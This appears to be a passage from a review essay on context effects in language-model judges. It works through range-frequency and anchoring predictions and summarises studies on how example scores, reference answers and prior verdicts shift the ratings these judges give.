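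Range-frequency theory explains the fall. With a 347-gram weight in the context, the range value of 141 grams drops from 1 to 86/292, or 0.29. The theory does not explain the rise, because a 141-gram anchor leaves the range unchanged and adds heavy items that outrank the others. The label "6" may have pulled the ratings up, but the experiment did not test the label separately from the weight.

The fall also has a less psychological explanation. Telling someone to call 347 grams a 6 redefines the scale, so a person who follows the instruction should give 141 grams a low number. Likewise, if a developer's example gives a 10 to an exceptional answer, a judge may score ordinary answers lower simply because it is applying the scale set by the example.

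According to Bless and Schwarz (2010), theories based on the distribution of surrounding items are especially good at specifying when contrast will occur. Anchoring theories mostly address assimilation. *Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion* found in two experiments with 200 adults that the two effects can occur together.

### One answer, four sets of examples

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, and the correct score for an answer of quality q out of 100 is 1 + 9q/100. The prompt contains five anchor examples with their correct scores. The judge then rates an answer with a true quality of 60, for which the correct score is 6.4.

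Range-frequency theory treats the answer and the five examples as one set of six. With evenly spread examples of quality 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the answer lies 60% of the way up the range, so its range value is 0.60. Three of the five examples are worse, so its frequency value is also 0.60. With w = 0.5, the judgment is 0.60 and the rating is 1 + 9 × 0.60 = 6.4.

When the examples are mostly low (0, 10, 20, 30 and 100), the range value is still 0.60, but the answer now ranks above four of the five examples. Its frequency value therefore rises to 0.80, which raises the judgment to 0.70 and the rating to 7.3.

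A judge that anchors on the average example would instead move its rating toward that average, which is 3.88 for the mostly low examples. With the weight of 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune study, the predicted rating is 0.64 × 6.4 + 0.36 × 3.88, or about 5.5. The weight is only an illustration, since nothing suggests that it applies to a judge.

A judge could also use the examples as intended, by interpolating between their scores. An example of quality 30 scores 3.7 and one of quality 100 scores 10. The new answer's quality is three-sevenths of the way from the first to the second, so it gets 3.7 + 3/7 × 6.3 = 6.4. Interpolation gives 6.4 with all four sets.

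| Quality of the examples | Range value | Frequency value | Range-frequency rating | Pull toward the average | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread: 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Narrow: 45, 50, 55, 62, 65 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Mostly low: 0, 10, 20, 30, 100 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Mostly high: 0, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

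The skewed sets separate the accounts best. With mostly low examples, range-frequency theory predicts a higher rating than with the evenly spread set, while a judge that moves toward the average would give a lower one. With mostly high examples, both predictions reverse. The direction of the range-frequency predictions doesn't depend on w being exactly 0.5, since w = 0.8 still gives 6.8 with mostly low examples and 5.7 with mostly high ones. The narrow set is less useful because both accounts predict a higher rating than with the evenly spread set.

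Most prompts print whole-number scores, and rounding can produce what looks like a context effect. If the developer rounds every example to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, interpolation gives 6.8, 6.7, 6.6 and 6.1 for the four sets in the order of the table. The rating is now lower with the mostly high set than with the mostly low one, as range-frequency theory also predicts, although the gap is 0.5 instead of 2.7. An experiment that looks for small effects should therefore print decimals or use a finer scale.

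### Tests that separate the accounts

**Hiding the scores.** If the prompt shows the five example answers without their scores, the judge has nothing to interpolate from. A judge that had been interpolating should fall back on the rubric and give the same rating with every set. Any pull from the printed scores should also disappear. Range-frequency theory predicts that the differences between the sets will remain, and may grow, because the judge no longer has scores that show how to use the scale.

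The opposite test keeps the answers and changes the scores. Adding one point to each printed score in the narrow set should raise an interpolating judge's rating from 6.4 to 7.4. If a judge instead moves its rating toward the average printed score with a weight of 0.36, the rating should rise by only 0.36. Range-frequency theory predicts no change, because the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

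The first two rows of the next table have the same three middle examples but different end points. In both rows, three examples are worse than the answer, so its frequency value stays at 0.60. Raising the end points lowers the range-frequency rating by about 1.4 points and slightly raises the rating of a judge that moves toward the average.

| Quality of the examples | Range-frequency rating | Pull toward the average | Interpolation |
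|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 50, 70, 80 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 30, 40, 50, 70, 100 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 0, 40, 50, 55, 100 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0, 10, 65, 70, 100 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |

The mostly low and mostly high sets have the same end points, so range-frequency theory attributes the whole difference of 2.7 points to rank. But Helson's adaptation-level theory also predicts a lower rating among mostly high examples, because their average is higher. The third and fourth rows of the table rule out the average as an explanation, because both sets run from 0 to 100 and have an average of 49. The answer ranks above four examples in one set and two in the other, so only range-frequency theory predicts a difference.

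In the last row, every example is worse than the answer, so the formulas put the answer at the top of the set and give it a 10. They would also give a 10 to an answer of quality 45 or 95. A judge that has learned from training what better answers look like is unlikely to produce such an extreme result. Even a smaller rise in the score would be evidence against a simple pull toward the average.

**Using a finer scale.** On a 5-point scale with w = 0.5, the mostly low and mostly high sets give ratings of 3.8 and 2.6, which differ by 30% of the scale's width. Parducci and Wedell found that skew has less effect on people when there are more categories. If w rose to 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 100, the difference would be about 12 points, compared with about 30 at w = 0.5. A pull toward the average gives no particular reason to expect this reduction.

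The result would need careful interpretation. A finer scale reduces rounding errors, so the effect could also shrink in a judge that interpolates from rounded scores. In people, the effect probably shrinks because they want to give identical items identical ratings. Five different examples contain no identical items, so the effect may not shrink even in a judge that follows range-frequency theory.

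### Copying the examples' labels

Language models may also show assimilation for a reason that does not depend on any resemblance to people. In few-shot prompting, a few solved examples appear in the prompt before a new case, and models sometimes favour the label that appears most often among the examples (majority-label bias) or the one nearest the end (recency bias). A judge with anchor examples is prompted in the same way, except that its labels are scores.

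Zhao and colleagues reported majority-label bias in 2021. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined what kind of error it causes in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*. They gave GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to classify others, varying the mix and order of the four labels. More positive examples generally made the model more likely to answer "positive". But with most prompts, it still ranked a randomly chosen positive review above a randomly chosen negative one more than 95% of the time. Its classifications were much less reliable, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) that barely reached 0.8.

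The examples had mainly changed how readily the model used each label rather than its ability to order the reviews. Jiang and colleagues could therefore correct much of the error by estimating how often the model would use each label overall and dividing each label's probability by its rate. Across 12 tasks and 12 models, this raised F1 by up to 27 percentage points.

These experiments are old. The largest model had 33 billion parameters, and the tasks used a few separate categories instead of a scale of quality. More recent studies still show possible signs of the problem, such as the pull of the latest essay grades in the study by Kubesch, Huber and Havas and of past outcomes in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. Neither result proves that the models were copying, because a grader that has just learned the correct grades of several essays may reasonably conclude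 that the marker is strict.

Copying and a pull toward the average often predict a shift in the same direction, so separating them requires a set of example scores whose average differs from the most common score. Suppose the printed scores are 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10, which average 6.4, and the answer being judged also deserves 6.4. A pull toward the average should then have no effect, while a judge that copies the most common score should return 4 more often. The full distribution of repeated ratings is more useful here than the mean, because copying would produce a cluster of 4s.

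Changing the order of the examples is a simpler way to test for recency bias. Range-frequency theory, interpolation and a pull toward the average each predict that reordering the same examples won't change the rating. If a developer lists the examples from worst to best, the last score is 10 in three of the four sets in the worked example. A judge with recency bias could then give high ratings with all three, which would hide the effect of skew unless the developer varied the order.

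### What may not carry over from people

The range-frequency and anchoring predictions come from experiments on people, which differ from a scoring prompt. In most of the range-frequency experiments, people chose every number themselves. A judge usually has a rubric and often has scored examples. Both show what a 7 means, so rank may matter little. The experiment by Sherif and colleagues is a closer match because it gave people a labelled weight, but only one per session.

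People also learned many of the sets over repeated trials, while a judge may see five examples once. Those five may be a small part of the relevant context, because the model was trained on a vast number of answers. If the answers from training also set its standards, moving the best and worst examples will have less effect than the formulas predict, as happened with the end points in Birnbaum and Rouvere's salary experiment.

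Quality is harder to control than weight. The worked example depends on the judge being able to place every answer on one scale from 0 to 100, but anchor examples are usually answers to different questions. An explanation of why the sky is blue and an explanation of the moon's phases may not be comparable, and a judge that puts them in the wrong order will not show the predicted effect of rank. An experimenter can check the judge's ordering by having it compare each example with the answer before using the examples as context.

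In the original anchoring experiments, people first said whether the true value was above or below the anchor. The effect was weaker or absent without this comparison, which scoring prompts rarely ask for. Showing the judge an earlier rating of the same answer is closer to those experiments than showing it a score for another answer.

The numerical values in these accounts are the part least likely to carry over to a language model judge. A value of 0.5 for w is typical of people rating things such as weights and salaries, and the value of 0.36 for a comes from two medians in one study. A language model also produces its score as text, and may be biased toward certain numbers whatever the examples are. GPT2-XL, for instance, was so biased toward "positive" that it generally predicted that label unless all four examples were negative. If a judge were similarly biased toward 7 or 8, its most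 likely score could change little even if the examples changed the probabilities of the other scores.

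## How do scored examples and reference answers change a judge's scores?

When a prompt contains a scored answer, judges' ratings tend to move toward that score or show no clear shift, and they rarely move away from it. Reference answers, which respond to the same question as the answer being judged, produce the largest measured changes. Li and colleagues began with a stray 4-point example that shifted unrelated scores, but their experiments tested reference answers instead.

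### Reference answers scored from 1 to 5

The judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small and two sizes of Qwen3. They rated answers from 1 to 5 on several benchmarks. Two of these, BiGGen Bench (2,780 answers) and FLASK (2,001), have human scores and a reference answer worth 5 for each question. To get references worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, Li and colleagues had one model write an answer that fitted the rubric's description of the score and a second model check the fit. If the answer failed the check, they generated another. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o alternated as writer and reviewer.

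Li and colleagues used two measures of how far scores moved from those given with a baseline prompt, which had no reference answer. The flip rate is the percentage of answers whose score differs from the baseline score. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change, counting unchanged scores as zero. On BiGGen Bench, adding a reference answer with a score of 5 gave GPT-4o a flip rate of 46% and a mean absolute deviation of 0.56, so the scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. The table compares this with the effect of reordering the rubric or replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals.

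| Judge | Flip rate, new rubric order or score labels | Flip rate, score-5 reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17–24% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20–31% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25–29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small | 22–31% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31–46% | 36% |

Judges' scores vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, and these figures include no repeat of the baseline to show how many scores would change by chance. But switching to Roman numerals changed only 17% of GPT-4o's scores, so noise is unlikely to account for the 46% that changed with a reference answer. Of all the judges, GPT-4o changed its scores least when only the format changed and most when it saw a reference. This suggests that it was using the reference rather than reacting to any change in the prompt.

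Li and colleagues also looked at how often each judge gave each score, because neither measure shows whether scores went up or down. When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, judges tended to give other answers scores close to it. This assimilation was clearest in DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models. Contrast would have made other answers look better beside a 2-point reference, and interpolation would have left their scores about the same, provided the reference deserved its 2.

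A score-5 reference did not pull ratings toward 5 in the same way, and it gave the best agreement with human scores. One likely reason is that a full-mark answer shows the judge what a complete reply contains, while a 2-point answer mostly shows one way of failing. The 5-point answers also came with the benchmarks, whereas models wrote the other references. Because the text and the score changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the pull came from the score itself.

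### Why a large change can improve accuracy

A flip rate of 46% measures how much the judge's scores differ from the baseline scores, not from the correct ones, so it doesn't show that the judge got worse. If the baseline scores are poor, the judge can only improve by changing them. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Answer | Human score | Judge without reference | Judge with reference |
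|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reference changes three of the five scores, a flip rate of 60%, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.8. Yet the average error falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the correlation with the human scores rises from 0.48 to 0.92. Without the reference, the judge gives every answer a 4 or a 5. In the real experiment, DeepSeek-V3 also gave high scores when it had no reference, with more than half of the answers getting a 5.

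Without a reference, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. In a separate check, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a score-5 reference and took the majority of three ratings. The correlations were then 0.60 and 0.63, though part of that gain may come from the vote. The 46% therefore mixes the useful information in the reference with any bias from its label. An unlabelled reference answer would have been a better baseline for measuring the label's effect.

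A false reference answer can also make scores less accurate without making the ranking of the answers worse. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Correct solutions in the prompt reduced the models' errors and improved their ranking of the answers. Deliberately false solutions made the marks less accurate but did not make the ranking worse. The models evidently relied on the solution they were given, even though models this strong can solve many such problems themselves.

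Essays gave nearly the opposite result. The same team had models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. Without examples, the models marked more harshly than people did and spread their marks more widely. Adding marked example essays brought the models' average close to the human average and made their spread narrower than the human spread. But the models' ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking.

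The examples thus corrected the average mark without making the models any better at telling good essays from bad ones, as judged by the human markers. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order matches the average and the spread but puts every pair of essays in the wrong order. Their essay result looks more like assimilation, where scores move towards the example marks, than interpolation, which requires the judge to place each essay correctly among the examples. The human markers' reliability limits this conclusion, because no judge can agree closely with an unstable ranking.

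### One or two examples from other questions

Anchor examples in the strict sense have had much smaller measured effects. Lail and Markham tested four versions on RewardBench 2. Three used an example from another question, picked at random from the same category as the one being judged, such as mathematics or safety. The "high" version showed that other question's correct answer, the "low" version showed a wrong one, and the third version showed one of each. The fourth took its example from a different category. The table gives the percentage of questions on which GPT-5.4 scored the correct answer above the other three answers.

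| Example in the prompt | One rating per answer | Average of eight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| High and low | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Different category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one rating, none of the gains exceeds the baseline's 2.1-point margin of error. Lail and Markham conclude that the examples helped by reducing noise in the judge's scores, which averaging eight ratings does better. An example from another category worked as well as a high example from the same one, so the examples probably clarified the scale rather than the subject. A single sentence on what to look for in each category helped more, raising accuracy with eight ratings to 83.6%. Adding a low example to that sentence reduced accuracy to 82.6%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 79.2%.

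These results are almost no help in determining whether the examples shifted the scores. Accuracy depends only on which answer wins, and that doesn't change if all four scores shift equally, if the scale stretches, or if the gaps between scores change but their order stays the same. Range-frequency theory predicts only effects of these kinds. For example, a generous example could add 2 points to all the answers to one question, and a harsh one could take 2 points off all the answers to another, without affecting accuracy.

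The exception is ties, which count as errors here. An example that lowers scores could separate answers that had tied at 10. This might be why the low example gave the largest gain. It might also be why the gain disappeared with eight ratings, which cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5% without any example. This is a guess, because Lail and Markham report accuracy for each kind of example but not average scores.

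Averaging repeated ratings would not remove a shift caused by an example. If the example lowers every rating by a point, the average of eight ratings will also be a point lower. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated ratings of an essay made the score more stable but no more accurate.

### Larger sets of examples

One or two examples can show only a small part of the scale. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024), Song, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to several hundred examples and had it rate solutions to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each example contained a problem, a solution, a rating and a reason for the rating. GPT-4o had produced these ratings and reasons itself when prompted without examples.

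When GPT-4o rated the same solutions twice without examples, nearly half of the ratings differed. Agreement between the two sets of ratings rose as Song and colleagues added examples, then levelled off. Adding problems and solutions without ratings made hardly any difference. When GPT-4o compared its own evaluations, it preferred those it had written with many examples, even after Song and colleagues accounted for its bias toward one position.

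Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that gave every solution an 8 would be perfectly consistent. The test of quality is circular, because the same model wrote the examples, gave the ratings and chose the better evaluation. The example ratings came from GPT-4o's own unaided judgments, so their average was probably close to that of the ratings it would have given without examples. If its ratings shifted toward the examples, they would become more consistent without changing much on average. Song and colleagues did not measure whether the average changed.

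Scored examples that cover the whole scale evenly do not always stop a judge from avoiding the highest and lowest scores. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score drawings of clock faces, which clinicians rate from 0 to 5 when screening for cognitive impairment. The models often gave a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. Giving GPT-5 five example drawings for each of the six scores did not eliminate the problem.

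That result does not fit interpolation well, because the judge had five examples of a 0 and five of a 5 to match against. It does not fit range-frequency theory well either. People tend to use all the categories equally often, and the test set held about 100 drawings at each score, so a judge with the same tendency would have given about the right number of 0s and 5s. GPT-5 seems to have already tended to avoid extreme scores, and 30 examples were not enough to change that.

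### Changing the mix of good and bad examples

A more direct test of skew keeps the number of examples the same and changes how many are good. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) ran this test in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, using a judge that only accepts or rejects answers. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and it compared answers to questions about videos with the correct answers. Its prompt contained four examples with verdicts, of which one, two or three were acceptances. It judged the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks every time.

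People accepted 56.5% of the answers on the first benchmark. The judge accepted 58% when one of its four examples was an acceptance, about 55% when two were, and 86% when three were. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven. The pattern was the same on the second benchmark, where people accepted 63.5% of the answers. The judge accepted between 61.5% and 66% with the first three sets of examples and 83% with the last.

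The judge's verdicts show assimilation to the examples only when most of the examples are acceptances. Range-frequency theory predicts the reverse, since an answer should look worse among mostly good examples. Copying the most common label would explain the jump to 86%, but the acceptance rate should then also have fallen when most of the examples were rejections, and it didn't. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned slightly toward acceptance, so examples of rejection only cancelled the lean. Their figures give this little support. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on the first benchmark. On the second, it accepted more than people did with one balanced set and fewer with the other.

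The jump also appeared with only one set of four examples, which had a different mix of question types from the others. On the full first benchmark, acceptance ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example the prompt contained, although the model that wrote the answers saw the example too.

In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 72 essays by English learners on a five-point scale. The prompts included example essays that experts had graded high, medium or low, with scores of 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Yoshida tried all 27 ordered combinations of three grades, with three different sets of essays for each, then used regression to estimate how the ratings depended on the number of examples with each grade and on the grade of the last one.

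The last example had the clearest effect, with ratings moving toward its score (assimilation, or recency bias). The coefficients, converted back to the five-point scale, imply that the GPT-3.5 models gave ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points higher when the last example had a high score instead of a low one and the overall mix of grades stayed the same. For the GPT-4 models, the difference was never more than 0.06 points.

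The mix of grades mattered much less. Replacing one high example with a low one, while keeping the last example's grade the same, changed ratings by less than 0.02 points in five of the six versions. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, it raised them by about 0.06. Yoshida counts this version's result as majority-label bias, but that bias would have lowered the ratings, so the increase is a tiny contrast effect. The same model also gave lower ratings when the last example was low, so it showed slight contrast with the set as a whole and stronger assimilation to the last example.

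### The missing test of spread and skew

No study appears to have varied the spread and the skew of anchor examples separately and reported how each affects a judge's ratings. The central prediction of range-frequency theory is therefore untested in language model judges. Ahmad and colleagues changed the skew but allowed only two verdicts, so they could not measure spread. Lail and Markham probably widened the spread in their version with both a high and a low example, but they measured only which answer won.

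Yoshida's prompts come closer than the analysis does. Some contain two high examples and one low, and others contain one high and two low. The end points are the same in both, so only the skew differs. A medium essay outranks one of the three examples in the first case and two in the second, which raises its frequency value from 1/3 to 2/3. With w = 0.5, its rating on a five-point scale should rise by

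4 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67 points.

The largest estimate from the regression, 0.06, is about a tenth of that. The regression is an imperfect test because it pools these prompts with all the others, including those whose three examples have the same grade. Still, it suggests that rank influences these models far less than it influences people, perhaps because the printed scores already show what a medium essay should get.

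Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offer another hint, though they studied emotional ratings rather than judging. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, even small amounts often got strong ratings, and larger amounts got only slightly stronger ones. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all 40 outcomes in one prompt, their ratings rose almost linearly with the amount. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models used the other amounts to spread their ratings across the scale.

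The range value alone predicts a straight line. The amounts bunch near zero, with half of the wins at £2 or less, so a £2 win outranks 29 of the other 39 outcomes although it is only 58% of the way up the range. Range-frequency theory with w = 0.5 predicts a rating of about 16 for a £2 win, while the range value alone predicts about 8. If a £12 win gets the full 50, the fitted curves for both models put a £2 win at about 9. Both models' ratings therefore seem to depend mostly on range and very little on rank, which would mean w is close to 1.

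Scoring answers may not work the same way. The prompts gave the amounts as numbers, so the models could have calculated a position on the scale without comparing the outcomes as a person would. An answer's quality has no number unless the developer prints a score beside it. Marks and Vollberg also never varied the spacing of the amounts, so they could not tell whether moving them closer together in one part of the range would change the ratings.

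## Do earlier scores and verdicts pull the next score toward them?

When a prompt includes a low earlier score for an answer, most judges rate that answer lower. Earlier verdicts on other items don't reliably pull judges toward them, and in the main experiment that tested this, judges moved slightly away from the verdicts they had seen.

### A random prior score

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the main test of how earlier scores affect the next one. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, divided equally among summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional work and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges then scored the 20 answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

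The judges scored each answer with three prompts. The first had no metadata, the second included only a note that the answer was a revision, and the third added to that note an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score. The prior score was always below the pass mark, as it would be in a system that sends only rejected answers back for another rating. Each judge scored each answer 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempted ratings, of which 185,271 were usable. The table compares the prompt that included a prior score with the one that had no metadata.

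| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell for every judge, but the drop for Llama-3.1-8B and the two rises in acceptance rate are indistinguishable from zero. The effect on acceptance depends on how many scores started close to 4. Gemma-2-9B's average fell much less than DeepSeek-R1's, but its acceptance rate fell more.

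With this many calls, the averages are precise for these 20 answers, but 20 answers are a small sample of what a judge might see. The 95% interval for Claude's average shift is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied so much between tasks. Across all judges, scores fell by 0.34 for factual questions but by only 0.05 for code review.

The limit at the top of the scale cannot fully explain why scores fell. Scores near the top have more room to fall than to rise, so Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of judge and task where the average without metadata was between 3 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

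### Does the size of the prior score matter?

If a judge averaged its own opinion with the prior score, a prior score of 1 would lower its rating much more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this prediction with token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probabilities where the score begins show how close the judge came to writing a different digit, even if it wrote the same one every time.

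Kapetanovic and colleagues used GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 on a single creative-writing answer, with prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9. The average rating was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Without metadata, the probability that the score began with a 5 was 93%, and the probability that it began with a 4 was 7%. With a prior score, the probability of a 4 was almost 100% and practically the same for all four prior scores. They call this a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the metadata changes the rating but the size of the prior score makes little difference. This fits poorly with the idea that the judge's rating is simply pulled toward the prior score.

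However, the probe covered only the first digit, and the average of 4.36 means the judge was also using decimals. If GPT-4.1 gave the prior score a weight of 0.25, its rating of 5 would become 4.0, 4.25, 4.5 or 4.7, depending on the prior score. These ratings average about 4.4, close to the real result, and all begin with a 4. The flat probabilities are therefore compatible with a simple pull.

The same judge's ratings of a summarising answer did depend on the size of the prior score, rising by 0.27 for each extra point across the same four prior scores. The average rating without metadata was 4.25, and the four prior scores average 2.48. If the judge were averaging these two numbers with a weight of 0.27 on the prior score, its ratings would fall by 0.47. They fell by 0.43, so a simple weighted average describes the ratings well in this case.

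Tests on three Llama models add little evidence. Llama-3.2-3B gave slightly lower ratings when shown a prior score, but the value of that score made little difference. The two larger models barely reacted to the metadata, so their results cannot show whether the value of the prior score matters.

The prompt with the prior score also included an attempt number, so comparing it with the revision notice does not isolate the score's effect. A judge could reasonably treat an answer on its third attempt as having failed twice. Every prior score was also below the pass mark, so each one implied a rejection. If the judge gave lower ratings because of the rejection, the result would look like a threshold effect, because a 1 and a 3.9 both mean that the answer failed. Separating these explanations would require a prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the prior score, and another with prior scores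 above the pass mark.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two instructions that might reduce the prior score's effect on GPT-4.1's rating of the summarising answer. In one, they told the model to assess each rubric criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The last column of the table shows how much the rating rose for each extra point of prior score.

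| Instruction | No metadata | With prior score | Change | Rise per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Reasoning made the judge more dependent on the prior score, the opposite of what the insufficient-adjustment theory of anchoring would suggest. A straight line fitted to its ratings rises from about 3.1 at a prior score of 1 to about 4.5 at a prior score of 3.9. Perhaps a low prior score leads the judge to look for faults that would justify it, and the instruction to reason gives the judge more opportunity to do so. That would resemble selective accessibility, but the experiment did not test it.

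With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected the rating, but the rating still fell by almost half a point when the metadata was present. The warning raised ratings by about a quarter of a point both with and without the metadata, so the gap between them remained. The remaining drop seems to come from the metadata indicating that the answer is a revision or has already failed. These results come from one judge and one answer, so they are a poor basis for choosing between the two instructions in general.

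### Wrong labels in compliance checks

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip repeated the test on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled just under half of them correctly, and GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again.

The classifier had mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors without metadata, 23.0% with a revision notice, and 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label as the earlier verdict. The label and its accompanying metadata therefore prevented about half of the corrections.

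The 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly give clearer evidence of a pull. For each message, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The number of messages that received the label in the prompt rose from 25 to 41, while the number that received the other wrong label hardly changed (27 and 28). The judge therefore moved toward the particular verdict in the prompt, since metadata that merely made it less certain should have divided the new errors between the two wrong labels.

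The warning helped more here than with the summarising answer. With the warning, accuracy on these 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had judged correctly without metadata (4.3%), compared with 17 of 167 (10.2%) without the warning. With step-by-step reasoning, it switched on 20 of 149 (13.4%), though the effect on accuracy was too uncertain to say whether reasoning was better or worse than the ordinary prompt.

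The warning worked less well on the classifier's original errors. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them when it had the warning and no metadata, but only 22.5% when it also saw the wrong label.

### Hiding another judge's numbers

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of a score is to remove only the score and keep the rest of the text. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Consensus* with pairs of judges that discussed their ratings. The two judges were usually the same model, but one was told to be strict and the other lenient. They rated 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries on several criteria from 1 to 5, then read each other's evaluations and revised their scores four times. In one version, they saw each other's scores and reasons. In the other, they saw only the reasons, with every number masked.

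With the scores visible, the two judges finished 0.18 points apart on the essays and 0.08 apart on the summaries, averaged over six models. With the scores hidden, they finished 0.39 and 0.22 apart. The gap was smaller with visible scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Seeing each other's scores therefore brought the judges closer together than the written reasons alone did.

Despite this pull, hiding the scores made the ratings less accurate. The typical error, measured against human ratings, rose from 0.94 to 1.04 on the essays and from 0.81 to 0.99 on the summaries. The judges were already too harsh, and they became harsher when they couldn't see the scores. The lenient judge's scores may have been raising the average. Song and colleagues therefore describe the shared scores as a way for the judges to coordinate as well as a source of bias. A single judge with neither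 role and no discussion was more accurate than either version, with errors of 0.64 on the essays and 0.68 on the summaries.

### A run of earlier verdicts on other items

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested the effect of earlier verdicts on other items, rather than of a prior score for the answer being rated. In 84,088 calls, 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items. They judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They saw each item either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The answers in these histories were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly balanced.

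Temkit's abstract describes a shift of about five percentage points toward the most common answer in the history, but his detailed results do not support that description. His bias score measures how much the probability of a target answer changes from a new conversation. The target is "no" after a mostly-no or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly-yes history, so a negative score after a mostly-no history means the model answered "no" less often than in a new conversation.

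| History | Bias score | Change in the probability of "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 |

All three kinds of history made "yes" more likely. The five-point figure is the average of the three bias scores (−0.054), which has no clear meaning because the scores do not all measure the same answer. Temkit's examples show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 Nano called five borderline comments inappropriate in all ten runs when each was judged in a new conversation, but appropriate in all ten runs after a mostly-no history.

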